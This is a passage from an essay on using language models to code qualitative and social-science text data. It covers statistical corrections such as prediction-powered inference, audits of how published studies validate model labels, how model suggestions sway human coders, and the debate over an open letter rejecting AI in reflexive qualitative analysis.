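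The tests conflict on whether the model adds anything to the hand-coded sample. In the tweet replication with 10% of the tweets hand coded, the 95% confidence interval was 0.25 wide using the hand labels alone, 0.30 with corrected labels from the best model, and 0.46 with corrected labels from the worst. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera then combined the labels of three open-weight models into one prediction before correcting it. This gave a more precise estimate than correcting a single model's labels, as they report, but the interval was only about as narrow as with the hand labels alone.

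Baumann and colleagues, who found that labels from the best models led to a wrong conclusion about 31% of the time, also tested ways to correct for model errors. When they mixed human and model labels without correction, they got false positives for 30% to 38% of the hypotheses where there was no real difference. With 100 human labels and no model, the figure was about 10%. One correction, related to design-based supervised learning, has people code more of the texts a model is likely to get wrong. With 100 human labels, it reached the intended rate of 5%. But the corrections missed many more real differences than the uncorrected mixture did, by up to 60 percentage points. On average, 1,000 human labels alone gave the lowest overall risk of a wrong conclusion, about 20%. Adding a strong model's labels reduced the risk only when people could code very few texts.

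In *Data Annotation with Large Language Models*, Eddie Yang, Yaosheng Xu and colleagues similarly found that, for most of the studies they examined, design-based supervised learning began to help only with about 800 to 1,000 human labels.

Card finds both results puzzling, and writes in *Language Model Hacking* that the correction should in theory tend to be better than using the hand labels alone. A small sample should make a corrected estimate less precise, but not biased. Card wonders whether a few unusual cases distort Baumann and colleagues' averages, and objects that Yang and Xu's team compared the corrected standard errors with those from uncorrected model labels. Uncorrected standard errors ignore systematic error, so larger corrected ones don't show a flaw in the correction, and the relevant comparison is with standard errors from hand coding alone.

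Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues (2025) report a more favourable result in *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates*. They compared design-based supervised learning and prediction-powered inference on four datasets, using labels from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and three other models. With 200 or more hand labels, each method came closer on average to the full hand-coded result than the sample of hand labels alone did. With fewer than 200, the corrections became unstable. Design-based supervised learning did better on average than prediction-powered inference, but on a misinformation dataset it did worse than hand labels alone at every sample size, and the researchers looked for a reason without finding one.

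### What could explain the conflict

Part of the disagreement comes from whether the correction is compared with uncorrected labels or with hand coding alone. Suppose there is a real gap of 5 points between the two groups of care workers. A corrected analysis would find it significant about 60% of the time with 400 hand-coded posts per group, and only about 20% of the time with 100. An analysis of uncorrected labels would find the gap far more often, but it would also find a gap where none existed. A corrected analysis can therefore be expected to miss more real differences than an uncorrected one, which Baumann and colleagues call an inherent trade-off. In this example, hand coding alone would do worse than the correction, finding the gap 34% of the time with 400 posts per group and 12% with 100.

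Rare codes could explain the cases in which hand coding alone did better, even if the model was accurate. Suppose 5% of posts mention an injury, and the model catches 90% of these but wrongly flags 10% of the others. The model is 90% accurate, but the differences between human and model labels have a variance of 0.092, compared with 0.048 for the human labels alone. Adding the model's raw labels would make the standard error about 39% larger. Using the best weight λ, or a learned prediction, would instead cut the variance by about a quarter. Baumann and colleagues split tasks with up to 48 categories into yes-or-no codes, many of which must have been rare.

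The size of the dataset also matters. If people have already coded half the texts, the model can add information only about the other half. In the care worker example, the model labels 50 times as many posts as people do, whereas Baumann and colleagues used at most 10,000 texts per task, and many tasks had far fewer. Audinet de Pieuchon and colleagues found that both corrections tended to improve as they added texts without hand labels.

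Very small samples cause a different problem, because they contain too few human labels to learn a good prediction from, and each error carries a large weight. In the tweet replication, 10% of the data was fewer than 300 tweets, close to the range where Audinet de Pieuchon and colleagues saw instability.

Researchers can judge beforehand whether a model is worth using. A pilot sample shows how closely its labels track the human ones, and *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides formulas and software for calculating how many hand labels a corrected analysis will need. If the model's labels carry no information, the formulas reduce to the usual ones for hand coding.

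### Keeping the model's probabilities

A single label doesn't show how close the model's decision was. Wang and Li's *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) asked three recent models for the probability of every category and tested whether keeping these probabilities improves the corrected estimates. The data were news sentences, online comments that might be hate speech, and reports of protests. In 2,000 repeated samples per dataset, the study measured how far the regression coefficients were from those based on the full set of human labels.

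| Method | Hate speech, 300 hand-coded | Protests, 450 hand-coded |
|---|---|---|
| Hand coding alone | 5.23 | 5.19 |
| Single labels, uncorrected | 5.51 | 3.47 |
| Probabilities, uncorrected | 5.16 | 3.46 |
| Single labels, direct correction | 5.67 | 5.34 |
| Probabilities, direct correction | 4.84 | 4.38 |
| Single labels, learned prediction | 4.81 | 4.26 |
| Probabilities, learned prediction | 4.66 | 4.09 |

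*Typical error of the coefficients, in percentage points, with labels from Claude Sonnet 5. "Direct" means that the correction used the model's output as it was.*

Using probabilities reduced the error in all nine combinations of model and dataset, with either kind of correction. With a learned prediction, the reduction was at most about 4%. Wang and Li estimate that this is equivalent to saving roughly 6% to 12% of the hand coding on the news sentences and protest reports, and less on hate speech. The probabilities don't have to be well calibrated, because the human labels still determine what is being estimated.

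The table also helps explain why the tests conflict. For all three models on both datasets, directly correcting single labels gave a larger error than hand coding alone, while learning a prediction first gave a smaller one. The second method's advantage over hand coding may be slightly overstated, because Wang and Li's baseline filled in the same constant for every uncoded text instead of fitting an ordinary regression to the coded ones.

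On the protest reports, the uncorrected labels came closest of all, evidently because their bias was smaller than the random error that a correction based on 450 reports introduces. Correction therefore loses some precision when the model is good, but it prevents serious errors when the model is bad, such as those in the uncorrected labels for the tweets about Congress.

### Committing to a configuration

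Even with correction, a researcher can try many configurations and report the most convenient one. Corrected estimates from different models are estimates of the same quantity, but their errors differ, and some may be statistically significant by chance. Baumann and colleagues recommend preregistration, which means publicly recording the hypotheses, model, prompts and settings before the analysis. The *Methodological Guide* adds that researchers should decide in advance how closely the model's labels must match people's, based on what the later analysis requires, so that they know when to stop adjusting the prompt.

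Preregistration works less well for model labels than for most data because a researcher can label a few thousand posts for a few dollars and then register the prompt that gave the desired result. It is harder to run a psychology experiment in secret before registering it.

A stricter approach is to preregister the analysis for a model that doesn't exist yet. The researcher develops the procedure on current models, registers it with a rule for which future models are eligible, and runs the final analysis on the first eligible model to be released. Because that model isn't available when the procedure is registered, the researcher can't tune the prompt to it. A prompt that produces a false result with today's model may also not produce it with the next, since a prompt's effect often differs between models. The rule has to be specific, because a minor update from the same provider might repeat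 the previous version's errors. The researcher also has to wait for a release. This approach guards only against selective reporting. If the next model also miscodes a relative's advice as a complaint, the false gap between the care workers will reappear even if the researcher reports everything honestly.

Baumann and colleagues also favour multiverse analysis, in which researchers report the results of all reasonable configurations instead of choosing one, so readers can see if a finding holds in only three of forty. Card doubts that anyone can say which configurations are reasonable, because almost any plausible prompt might qualify, and points out that running them all could take enormous resources. Pipal and colleagues estimate that coding 100,000 tweets on four variables costs $337. At that price, 90 configurations would cost about $30,000, although batching requests or using a sample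 would make this much cheaper.

A more serious problem is that the configurations can agree on a wrong answer. In a multiverse analysis of the tweets about Congress, all ten estimates would have had the wrong sign, and only the human labels revealed the error.

### When the human labels are wrong

Both corrections move an estimate towards what the human coders would have found. Suppose the people who code the care workers' posts also mistake some relatives' advice for complaints, and wrongly flag 10% of the posts that aren't complaints in group B but none in group A. The corrections would then move group B's estimate towards 30% + 0.10 × 70% = 37%. The false gap between the groups would return, and a random hand-coded sample and a valid formula would now seem to support it.

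Adding a second coder may not help. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (Chew and Williams, 2026) simulated coders who tended to make mistakes on the same difficult texts. Standard design-based supervised learning, using the majority label of two coders, underestimated a true regression coefficient of 1 by at least 0.4, and its 95% confidence intervals never contained the true value. The estimated share of texts with the code was almost exactly right, so checking that share would not have revealed the problem.

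Chew and Williams propose a second correction, for mistakes in the human labels. People code a random sample of the texts, and an expert reviews a random part of that sample, again with known chances of selection. The expert's decisions are used to correct the coders' labels, which are then used to correct the model's. The expert can concentrate on texts the coders disagree about but must also review some they agree on, because coders sometimes make the same mistake. In the simulations, this method removed the bias. In a test on about 116,000 Wikipedia comments, which treated the labels of a separate panel of crowdworkers as the truth, it reduced the bias in one coefficient from 0.33 to 0.01. It was also more precise than using only the reviewed texts, except in a simulation where the coders' labels were so poor that they added almost no information.

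The method depends on the expert being right. Chew and Williams define the target as the label the expert review would give, and show that any bias in that review passes into the final estimate. If the expert also reads a sister's advice as a complaint, the corrected share for agency workers will still be too high.

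## What researchers do in practice

Correcting a model's errors requires a random sample of texts that people have coded independently. Researchers can skip collecting this sample because the model labels every text with or without it. Two teams have examined whether published work includes such checks.

### Audits of published work

Desai, Card and Jacobs (2026), in *Validating LLMs in social science*, collected 2,143 papers published between 2022 and September 2025 in eight leading journals of political science, psychology, sociology and behavioural science. In 27 of the papers, none of them from the three sociology journals, researchers had prompted a language model to measure a social concept. The model coded texts or other data in 47 of the 50 tasks in these papers and simulated survey respondents in the other three. Researchers most often used the model's output directly in the paper's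 main analysis.

In 29 of the 50 tasks, the researchers gave the concept only as a word or short phrase. For one task, they asked the model whether a post was offensive and requested a 1 or a 0, without explaining what counted as offensive. Only four tasks had prompts with detailed rules about what to include and exclude. Desai and colleagues warn that researchers who leave a concept undefined hand control of it to the model. Longer definitions in the prompt sometimes make a model less accurate, but a written definition gives the researcher something to check the labels against, which Desai and colleagues consider its main purpose.

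The papers reported no validation for eight tasks, including five that supplied data for a main analysis. For 28 of the other 42 tasks, they reported only one kind of check, nearly always a comparison with other labels for the same concept. Some of these comparisons were weak. In eight tasks, the other labels came from off-the-shelf software such as LIWC, a program that counts words from fixed lists, and in six of those the researchers hadn't checked that the software worked on their texts. Some gold standards covered very little of the data, such as 50 posts out of 68,000. If a model matched the human label on 45 of 50 posts, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy would run from about 78% to 97%. A code that applied to 5% of posts would appear in only about two or three of the 50.

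Desai and colleagues recommend combining several kinds of check, including a test of whether the model has measured a related concept by mistake. In the care worker study, a researcher could collect passages in which workers are angry about their hours but haven't raised the matter with anyone. If the model codes many of them as complaints, it is probably detecting anger.

Only four papers explained how the researchers had turned the model's answers into labels. To deal with refusals, one team discarded texts that set off the provider's content filter, and another ran the model repeatedly until it returned a number. Discarding texts can bias the results. If hateful posts set off the filter more often than other posts, dropping them will make hate speech look rarer than it is.

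The audit's figures depend heavily on one person's judgement. Two coders each coded about half of the papers, and one then reviewed the other's work. This method doesn't produce an agreement score, but the coding is public, so others can check it.

Baumann and colleagues reviewed 93 papers that test models on coding tasks or advise researchers on how to use them. Of these, 85 recommend using models, at least under some conditions, and 48 of those 85 disregard validation. Since 77 of the 93 papers measured a model's performance on real data, at least 32 of the 48 must have done so. The 48 papers probably treat a good score on one dataset as a reason to use the model on others, without telling readers to test it on their own texts. Baumann and colleagues report that only four papers mention that labelling errors can lead to false conclusions in a later analysis, though they cite five.

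Audits can count only what authors disclose. Desai and colleagues searched for terms such as "LLM", "GPT" and "Claude", so they would have missed a team that coded its interviews with a chatbot and didn't mention it. They also left out researchers who asked a model for possible themes, because they included only uses that produced a number or a category. But some authors may have checked their labels without reporting it. Papers from 2025 also often describe coding done a year or more earlier. The audit is good evidence that leading journals accepted model labels with little validation, but weaker evidence of how researchers work in late 2026.

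### Workflows in which people decide

The Pew Research Center, an American research organisation best known for its polls, has tried using AI to help its coders, though it doesn't use AI to simulate public opinion, according to *How Pew Research Center is – and is not – using AI in our work* (Deane, 2026). Every year, Pew measures restrictions on religion in 198 countries and territories. Five trained coders spend about four months going through constitutions and reports from governments, the United Nations and other organisations to answer more than 30 questions about each country. Two of them review each law, policy or event independently and then settle their disagreements.

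Most of that time goes into finding the relevant passages rather than deciding how to classify them. *Can AI Research Tools Help Code Data About Restrictions on Religion?* (Majumdar and Bestvater, 2026) describes two trials in which AI tools did the searching. Google's NotebookLM answered the codebook's questions using documents the team had uploaded. Nexis+ AI searched a database of news articles for material the team didn't already have. Both tools cite their sources, and the team's coders checked every citation. The team also compared the tools' summaries with its existing hand-coded data.

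Researchers can follow a citation to see whether the tool misreported a source, but they can find what it overlooked, such as a ban on street preaching, only by comparing its output with hand-coded data. That comparison is easier to interpret for NotebookLM, which had the same documents as the human coders. In the Nexis+ AI trial, people had coded some of the questions from Pew's standard sources, but the tool searched the news, so a difference on those questions could come from the documents instead of the tool. Leaving the classification to people only partly protects it from the tool's mistakes, because coders can't consider an event that the search never showed them.

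Other tools make suggestions throughout the analysis. Sharma, Cochrane and Wallace (2025) built DeTAILS, a program for thematic analysis of Reddit discussions. The researcher supplies a research question and some related papers, and the model suggests concepts to look for. It then codes part of the data and drafts a codebook, which the researcher edits. The model applies the edited codebook to the rest of the data, groups similar codes and proposes themes. The researcher can change anything at any stage. The program discards quotes that don't appear word for word in the original post.

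Eighteen qualitative researchers each used the tool on 30 discussions from a forum of their choice, in sessions of just over two hours. They gave it an average rating of 4.4 out of 5 for helping them finish tasks more quickly, and reported a low workload, at 26 out of 100. However, nobody did the same analysis without the tool, so the time savings are only the researchers' impression.

Sharma and colleagues also measured how much participants changed the tool's output, using F1 to compare it with each participant's edited version. An F1 of 1 means no changes. The average was 0.90 for the initial coding, 0.97 for the coding of the remaining posts, and 1.00 for the themes, so none of the 18 participants made any change to the themes that this measure could detect. Sharma and colleagues describe the scores as strong alignment, but the scores don't show that the themes were good. Participants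 may have agreed with the themes, or, near the end of a long session, they may have seen little reason to rework a set that looked finished.

The interviews support both explanations. One participant said that a code was fine but the quote attached to it didn't fit, which suggests that people were reading critically. But Sharma and colleagues report that novices sometimes trusted fluent output too much, and that participants often focused on checking the output instead of questioning their own assumptions. Experts didn't edit significantly more than novices, but with only six people in each group, the comparison could have detected only a large difference.

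Nyaaba, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Collaborative Inductive Thematic Analysis*, studied the changes researchers make to a model's codes. Three experienced researchers each used a customised GPT to analyse an interview about teacher education in Ghana, then revised its codes with tracked changes. They reworded some codes, deleted some, rejected some as invalid, added their own, and wrote comments on their decisions. Where the model had described a burden on a lecturer as "time and effort", one researcher told it to mention "emotional labor and professional strain" as well. The same researcher rejected a close paraphrase of the lecturer's words and insisted on the exact words. This suggests that experienced researchers will overrule a model when they are invited to.

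The researchers found that codes in the interviewee's own words were the most reliable and that the model's more abstract codes needed systematic revision. Not everyone would consider every revision an improvement. For example, "emotional labor" is an interpretation of what the lecturer said, which a reflexive researcher would welcome but a content analyst might want the codebook to justify. One check was also less independent than it seemed, because a researcher used the tool itself to see whether its codes covered the whole transcript. A person or a simple script would have been better. Because nobody analysed the interviews without the tool, the study can't show whether the final codes were better than those the researchers would have produced alone.

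### Using a literal reading to test the codebook

Nyaaba and colleagues treat the model's tendency to read text literally as a fault for people to correct. Fusaroli (2026) makes use of this tendency in *Qualitative coding schemes meet language models*, a set of notes from a two-day course at Aarhus University in November 2026. The 17 participants used language models to code conversations between children, some of them autistic, and their caregivers. They coded for conversational repair, which is what speakers do when one of them has misheard or misunderstood.

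Fusaroli wanted to make coding more demanding rather than faster. A model that applies a codebook literally will sometimes disagree with the experts, and the disagreement may expose an unwritten rule, a gap in the codebook, or a case that can't be settled from the text. Suppose the care worker study's codebook defined "caring duties" only as looking after someone who needs help. The research team would know that this meant family responsibilities, but a model applying the definition literally might also use the code whenever a worker described washing or feeding a resident, which is her job. The team would then see that the definition had to say "unpaid care outside work".

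Course notes can't show that codebooks improve more this way than through discussion among human coders, but the idea fits Dunivin's experience with the code "Academic Repute". It also gives the model a useful role even if its labels never enter the final data. Fusaroli leaves large-scale coding until last, once the researchers know where the model goes wrong and can account for its errors in their statistical analysis.

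### When coders adopt the model's suggestions

Human review protects against a model's errors only if reviewers reject its wrong suggestions. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested how suggestions affect coding in a preregistered experiment with 410 online workers. In the main part, workers used a 20-label codebook to code 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about Covid vaccination and community support. One group worked without help. Others saw GPT-4's labels as a list of suggestions, as a list identified as coming from AI, or as highlighted answers on the form. Five people coded each excerpt under each condition.

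| | No suggestions | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 labels that at least three of five people also gave | 40% | 81–87% |
| GPT-4 labels that all five people also gave | 8% | 28–38% |
| GPT-4's average F1, with the majority's labels as the gold standard | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Seconds per excerpt | 54 | 66–79 |

*Ranges cover the three ways of showing the suggestions. The F1 of 0.79 is for the plain list.*

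GPT-4's labels didn't change, so its F1 rose only because the workers had seen them. Llama 3.1's score rose by about as much, from 0.44 to 0.79, when workers saw its suggestions instead. Measuring a model's accuracy against its own labels after people have reviewed them would therefore greatly overestimate that accuracy. Workers adopted the suggestions even when told they came from AI.

GPT-4's suggestions also changed what a researcher would have concluded about the conversations. Without them, the label for people who based their vaccination decision on data applied to only four excerpts, making it the rarest of the three personal motivations in the codebook. With them, it applied to 19 excerpts and tied for second.

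The workers may still have been right to follow the model. Unaided workers agreed with each other only poorly or moderately, so the suggestions may have helped people understand a difficult codebook. With suggestions, workers reported more confidence in their answers and failed simple comprehension questions about as often as without them. Researchers could investigate further by comparing the labels of people who saw GPT-4's suggestions with those of people who saw Llama's. If both models helped people towards the right answers, the two groups should agree with each other more than unaided groups do, but if each group mainly copied its model, they should disagree where the models do.

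Expertise doesn't seem to remove the effect. In *The LLM Effect*, Choi, Akter and colleagues (2024) asked four policy experts to assign topics to interviews about AI policy in India. Each expert coded one interview with GPT-4's suggestions and another without. The experts made 44.0% of the topic assignments that GPT-4 had made when they worked without its suggestions, and 71.4% when they saw them. The increase varied from under three percentage points on one interview to over 53 on another. For each interview, the experts who saw suggestions were different from those who didn't, so some of that variation must come from differences between the experts.

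The suggestions also narrowed the experts' search for topics. In an earlier stage of the study, two experts who worked without the model agreed on a list of 27 topics, while two who saw the model's list of 22 chose 12, mostly from that list. All four then discussed both experts' lists and agreed on 20 topics. Five of these, including policing and surveillance, were missing from the model's list. With two experts in each group, personal style could explain the difference in length, but the missing topics show what a team could lose if everyone started from the same suggestions.

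With suggestions, the experts in one experiment sped up from 96 to 225 words a minute, while the online workers in another became slower. The workers may have slowed partly because those with suggestions had to answer an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were. The experts may also have saved time on long interviews by skimming passages that already had plausible labels, which would make errors easier to miss.

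Researchers need a task with known answers to test whether people accept wrong suggestions. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check suggested figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables in company reports, and controlled which suggestions were wrong. Participants who had to correct each error they flagged were more likely to accept wrong suggestions. Those who were sceptical of AI caught errors more reliably than those who favoured automation, and attitudes to AI predicted performance better than demographic traits did. Bonus payments for accuracy made no consistent difference.

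Reading a number from a table is much simpler than interpreting an interview, so the size of these effects may not carry over to qualitative coding. But many coding tools have the same imbalance, because accepting a label takes one click and changing it means searching the codebook for another. A team could reduce the imbalance by asking reviewers for a short reason whether they accept or change a label. It could also plant some wrong labels to see whether reviewers catch them.

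Adding more reviewers doesn't solve the problem if they all see the same suggestions. They may agree because each has followed the model, so a high kappa would no longer show that they had understood the codebook in the same way. Beck and colleagues also cite earlier work by Fort and Sagot, who found that people make more systematic errors when they review automatic labels and more random errors when they label from scratch.

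A statistical correction can also fail to remove a false gap if it relies on reviewed labels. In the care worker example, 400 hand-coded posts from each group removed the false gap of 7 percentage points. If the coders had seen the model's labels and fixed only half of its errors, the corrected shares would have been about 33.8% for agency workers and 30.3% for the others, leaving half of the false gap.

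The simplest precaution is for people to code before they see the model's labels. They can then use those labels to find passages they may have missed. *AI-Assisted Qualitative Coding*, guidance from the research organisation Innovations for Poverty Action (IPA), similarly presents AI as an extra layer of review. Coding a text first gives up most of the time the model would save on it, so on a large project a team would probably do this only for the random sample. On the remaining texts, people could review only some of the model's labels, such as those with low confidence, as *Agreement Is Not Quality* suggests for some codes. The labels could still sway reviewers, but the independent sample would let the team measure how many errors they missed.

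## The case against machine interpretation, and the replies

A team that codes before looking at the model's labels still gives the model some part in the analysis. In December 2025, *Qualitative Inquiry* published an open letter that rejects giving models any part in analysis in reflexive research. Jowsey and colleagues, including Braun and Clarke, wrote it on behalf of 419 experienced qualitative researchers from 32 countries.

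### Three claims in one letter

The signatories claim that language models cannot make meaning. In a passage De Paoli quotes, they call generative AI "simulated intelligence only", which works by statistical prediction "without any understanding of the world". On this view, a model that codes the care worker's remark about Denise has calculated which words are likely to come next without understanding anything about a woman who needs someone to cover for her when her son is ill.

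The signatories also claim that reflexive analysis requires a "subjective, positioned, and reflexive researcher". A positioned researcher has a place in the social world, perhaps as a former care worker or a manager's daughter, that affects what she notices. She is reflexive if she examines that influence. Because a model is not such a researcher, they consider using one inappropriate in every phase of reflexive analysis, including initial coding.

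Finally, they object on social and environmental grounds, including the energy that data centres use and the treatment of the workers who filter out toxic content, many of them in poorer countries. Glessmer (2026), in *Currently reading Jowsey et al. (2025)*, quotes their admission that this objection is more ethical than methodological, though they see all three objections as "interconnected".

Each claim could be true without the others. For example, a future model might understand language well and still have no social position from which to interpret an interview. A model that understands nothing might still help a researcher who understands the interviews. Several of the published replies answer only one of the claims.

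### The argument from reflexivity

Braun and Clarke had published most of the premises for the claim about positioned researchers before the letter appeared. Glessmer (2026), in *Currently reading Nguyen-Trung & Friese (2026)*, quotes a 2023 editorial in which they embrace subjectivity as a resource and reject "the notion that coding can ever be accurate". They also distinguish two kinds of theme, topic summaries and interpretive stories. A researcher could write down "good experiences in healthcare" before reading any interviews, but not "validation of my personhood". In the care worker study, "support at work" would be a topic summary and "favours buy silence" an interpretation.

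Combined with the letter, these ideas give an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. An interview has no single fixed meaning, so there is no correct coding for an analyst to recover.
2. A reflexive analysis is an interpretation that someone makes from a particular position. Its quality depends partly on how well that person examines the position's influence and explains it to readers.
3. Initial coding is already part of the interpretation.
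4. A language model has no position in the social world that it could examine or answer for.
5. Therefore a language model cannot carry out any phase of a reflexive analysis.

None of the premises is about accuracy, agreement with people or invented quotes. If a model came up with the theme "favours buy silence" and chose the same supporting passages as the researcher, a content analyst would call that a success. But for a reflexive researcher, much of the theme's value lies in how she reached it. She may have once kept quiet about her own hours, realised that this made her quick to hear silence as fear, and gone back to the workers who had sounded content. Similarly, a program could write a diary entry that nobody could tell from one of hers, but however good the program was, the entry would not be a record of her day.

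Most of the evidence on how well models perform, including Copilot's invented quotes and De Paoli's accurate ones, therefore neither supports nor weakens the argument from reflexivity. High agreement with human coders doesn't weaken it either, as Nguyen-Trung and Friese point out in the paper Glessmer discusses.

One could argue that models do have a position, because the three small models in Kotte's study made opinion on abortion look more moderate than human coders did. But that leaning is left over from training and doesn't give a model a place among other people. A model's account of where the leaning came from could also easily be a rationalisation.

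A more serious problem is that the argument's conclusion does not by itself justify the ban. Researchers may use tools that could not do the research. Nobody objects to a word processor's search function, for example, although it has no position in the social world. To rule out models in every phase, the signatories must also show that handing over part of the work takes away something the researcher's own interpretation depends on.

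That premise is plausible for initial coding. Glessmer warns that researchers who don't code by hand may not know their data well enough to tell whether it supports a conclusion, or whether they are asking the right question. Choi and colleagues' experiment supports this: experts who started from GPT-4's list of topics settled on far fewer topics than those who started from nothing. But the premise is a claim about how people work with models, so it can be tested, and it may hold for some tasks but not others. Glessmer is wary of letting a model summarise interviews, because plausible summaries are easy to accept under time pressure, but sees some use in having one find a half-remembered quote.

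Other critics focus on the researcher's relationship with the people studied. *Engaged and Responsible Scholarship* (2025), published in *Business & Society*, argues that placing a model between the two "displaces and distorts the conditions" for sound knowledge. Brailas and Katerelos (2025), in *Qualitative Inquiry in the era of artificial intelligence*, urge researchers to return their attention to the moment when they and their participants produce the data. This is persuasive when the interviewer is also the analyst, but less so for archived interviews, because a human analyst wasn't present at them either.

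### Opacity and the cost of checking

Couto Teixeira, Tschopp and Jobin (2025), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Qualitative Research Methods*, also conclude that generative AI is not a valid tool for qualitative coding, but mainly because researchers can't see or document how it works. They expect research that treats coding as measurement to be reproducible, and interpretive research to be dependable and confirmable. The latter roughly means that others can follow what the researcher did and trace the conclusions back to the data.

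They argue that models undermine both standards. Companies keep their training data and much of their technology secret, and replace models quickly. Most studies don't report the model, settings or prompts, and researchers have no shared procedure for verifying what a model produces. These problems reinforce one another. Researchers don't know what to document because they have no guidelines, and the missing documentation makes it hard to assess the risks that guidelines should address.

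The complaint about documentation is fair, as the audit by Desai and colleagues showed. But researchers can fix this themselves, and Couto Teixeira and colleagues cite some who already report the exact model and temperature. Using an open-weight model also solves the problem of versions that disappear. Neither step explains why a model gave a passage a particular code. Nobody can look inside a human coder to find out either, so content analysts test the coder's labels.

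De Paoli replies that people trust many things whose workings they can't see, such as aeroplanes. But passengers can trust aeroplanes because other people test and inspect them, so the comparison gives researchers a reason to trust a model coder only if someone has tested it on a hand-coded sample.

A better argument comes from Couto Teixeira and colleagues, who doubt that a model saves any time once a researcher has checked its coding. She can find wrong codes by checking the passages that the model coded, but to find missed ones she has to read all the others too. Research ethics requires benefits to outweigh risks, and since speed is the main benefit, the team sees little reason to use a model.

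Whether they are right depends on the size and purpose of the study. With the 40,000 posts by care workers, a random sample of 800 was enough to correct the totals, so nobody had to read the rest. A sample is much less useful for 20 interviews in which a single remark could change the whole interpretation. The researcher would have to read them all closely anyway, so the model would save her little work. The argument is therefore most convincing for small interpretive projects, which are also what the open letter is mainly about.

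### De Paoli and Turing's question

In 1950, the mathematician Alan Turing proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a test of whether a judge could tell a machine's answers from a person's. De Paoli similarly asks whether a machine's results can be "close enough to that of a human analyst", rather than whether a machine can perform a qualitative analysis.

De Paoli then works through nine objections, most of them modelled on ones that Turing had answered. Critics object that models lack understanding, and he replies that nobody can observe understanding in other people either, so researchers should judge the output. When a colleague told him that models would never grasp irony, he answered that such limits are usually asserted without a test, and that he knows plenty of people who don't grasp it. When critics call the output mere simulation, he asks whether it contains new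 and useful insights. Nguyen and Welch argue that the models' limits come from their basic architecture, so better prompts or larger models could not remove them. De Paoli demands empirical proof of this, which he says nobody has yet supplied.

This is a good answer to the claim about meaning when that claim is a prediction about what models can't do. Jowsey and colleagues wrote in their article on the Copilot experiment that such systems lack the human capacity to interpret latent codes or uncover deeper meanings. That is testable, and in its broadest form it looks wrong. GPT-4 worked out from a tweet about Down Syndrome Awareness Month that its author was a Republican, which most of Törnberg's experts failed to do. If the claim is only that models have no inner experience of meaning, no output could refute it, but it is also of little use for predicting which coding tasks they will get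 wrong.

De Paoli's question doesn't answer the argument from reflexivity, which is not about how close the results are. He calls it a category mistake to refuse an analysis that meets "accepted epistemic standards" because a machine produced it. But in reflexive research those standards cover how the researcher arrived at the analysis, so he is assuming the point in dispute. He also attributes to the critics a Cartesian belief that minds are made of a different substance from machines, which their argument doesn't require. Someone who thinks the mind is just the brain can still object that a model has never worked a night shift or depended on a manager's goodwill.

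His more promising reply is that researchers should study the person and the model together, as one hybrid system, which would put a positioned researcher back into the analysis. In his own re-analysis of the interviews about parents with traits of borderline personality disorder, he labels several of his choices as reflexivity, such as reusing scripts he already knew and setting the temperature to zero because he prefers stable output. These notes on procedure are useful, but a reflexive researcher would also want to know how he regards such parents and how that affected his interpretation of their words. An analyst using his method could add this. But if the model has read the interviews and drafted the themes, the analyst may have little interpretation of their own to examine.

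De Paoli doesn't think the machine would have done a better job than the original researchers, and he declines to answer yes to the question in his title.

### Using a model without handing over the interpretation

Other replies accept that reflexive research needs a positioned researcher but deny that using a model removes one. Friese, Nguyen-Trung and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Positions*, argue that generative AI can be a legitimate support in reflexive research if the researcher uses it critically and keeps close control. They compare it to the software that qualitative researchers have long used to organise their material, and warn that total rejection would cut the field off from wider developments. *Qualitative Inquiry* published their reply in March 2026, a month after publishing another argument against a categorical ban, *Why We Should Reject to Reject the Use of Generative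 Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

The comparison with older software is weaker than it looks, because a program such as NVivo, in its traditional form, stores and retrieves codes that a person has assigned, while a language model proposes the codes. But older software was never neutral either. Wheeler (2026), in *Technological reflexivity in practice*, compares NVivo, a similar program called MAXQDA, and ChatGPT in the analysis of survey answers, and treats the resulting claims as joint products of people and technology. If that is right, reflexive researchers should have been examining the influence of their software all along, and could do the same with language models.

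In the paper that Glessmer summarises, Nguyen-Trung and Friese agree with the letter that a model can't replace a reflexive analyst, and they also criticise prompts that ask it to. When a prompt tells Copilot to "familiarise yourself" with the data, they ask who "yourself" is supposed to be. They also object that the model can't store the recurring ideas it is told to note. That objection is weaker now that newer systems can keep notes from one step to the next, but no technical advance answers the question about "yourself".

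Nguyen-Trung and Friese propose that researchers stop asking the model to code and instead question it about the data, as a "non-human dialog partner". They argue that people code because no one can hold a whole dataset in mind at once, a limitation the model doesn't have. The model can find passages, summarise them and set out contrasting perspectives, while the researcher decides what they mean and whether anything counts as a theme. They see the model as an addition to the books, diagrams and colleagues that reflexive researchers already think with.

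This is probably the reply signatories should take most seriously, because it doesn't depend on comparing the model with a human standard. It has two weaknesses. Models don't always use the whole dataset; Copilot, for example, drew mostly on the first few pages. Coding may also do more than make up for a poor memory, since someone who has spent a week coding the care workers' interviews line by line has probably noticed things she would never have thought to ask a model about.

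Goh (2026), in *Qualitative researchers’ AI rejection is based on identity, not reason*, argues that a model need not be reflexive if it prompts reflexivity in the researcher. Goh runs AILYZE, which sells an AI platform for qualitative research. His main example is a study of 371 transcripts of children's classroom discussions, in which a model agreed with expert analysts 96% of the time. In one disagreement, the model counted a child's personal anecdote as evidence for an argument and the analysts did not. The analysts had to reconsider what counts as reasoning, and according to Goh the model was right.

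Fusaroli uses models in much the same way, to expose unwritten rules in a codebook. But Goh's example comes from the wrong kind of research to rebut the letter. If the analysts could be wrong about the anecdote, there was a right answer, and the signatories deny that reflexive coding has right answers. The example does suggest that disagreeing with a model can make people question their assumptions, and there is no obvious reason why this couldn't happen in reflexive work too. Goh also suggests that the signatories are defending their professional identity, which wouldn't weaken their argument even if true.

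### Who leads the analysis

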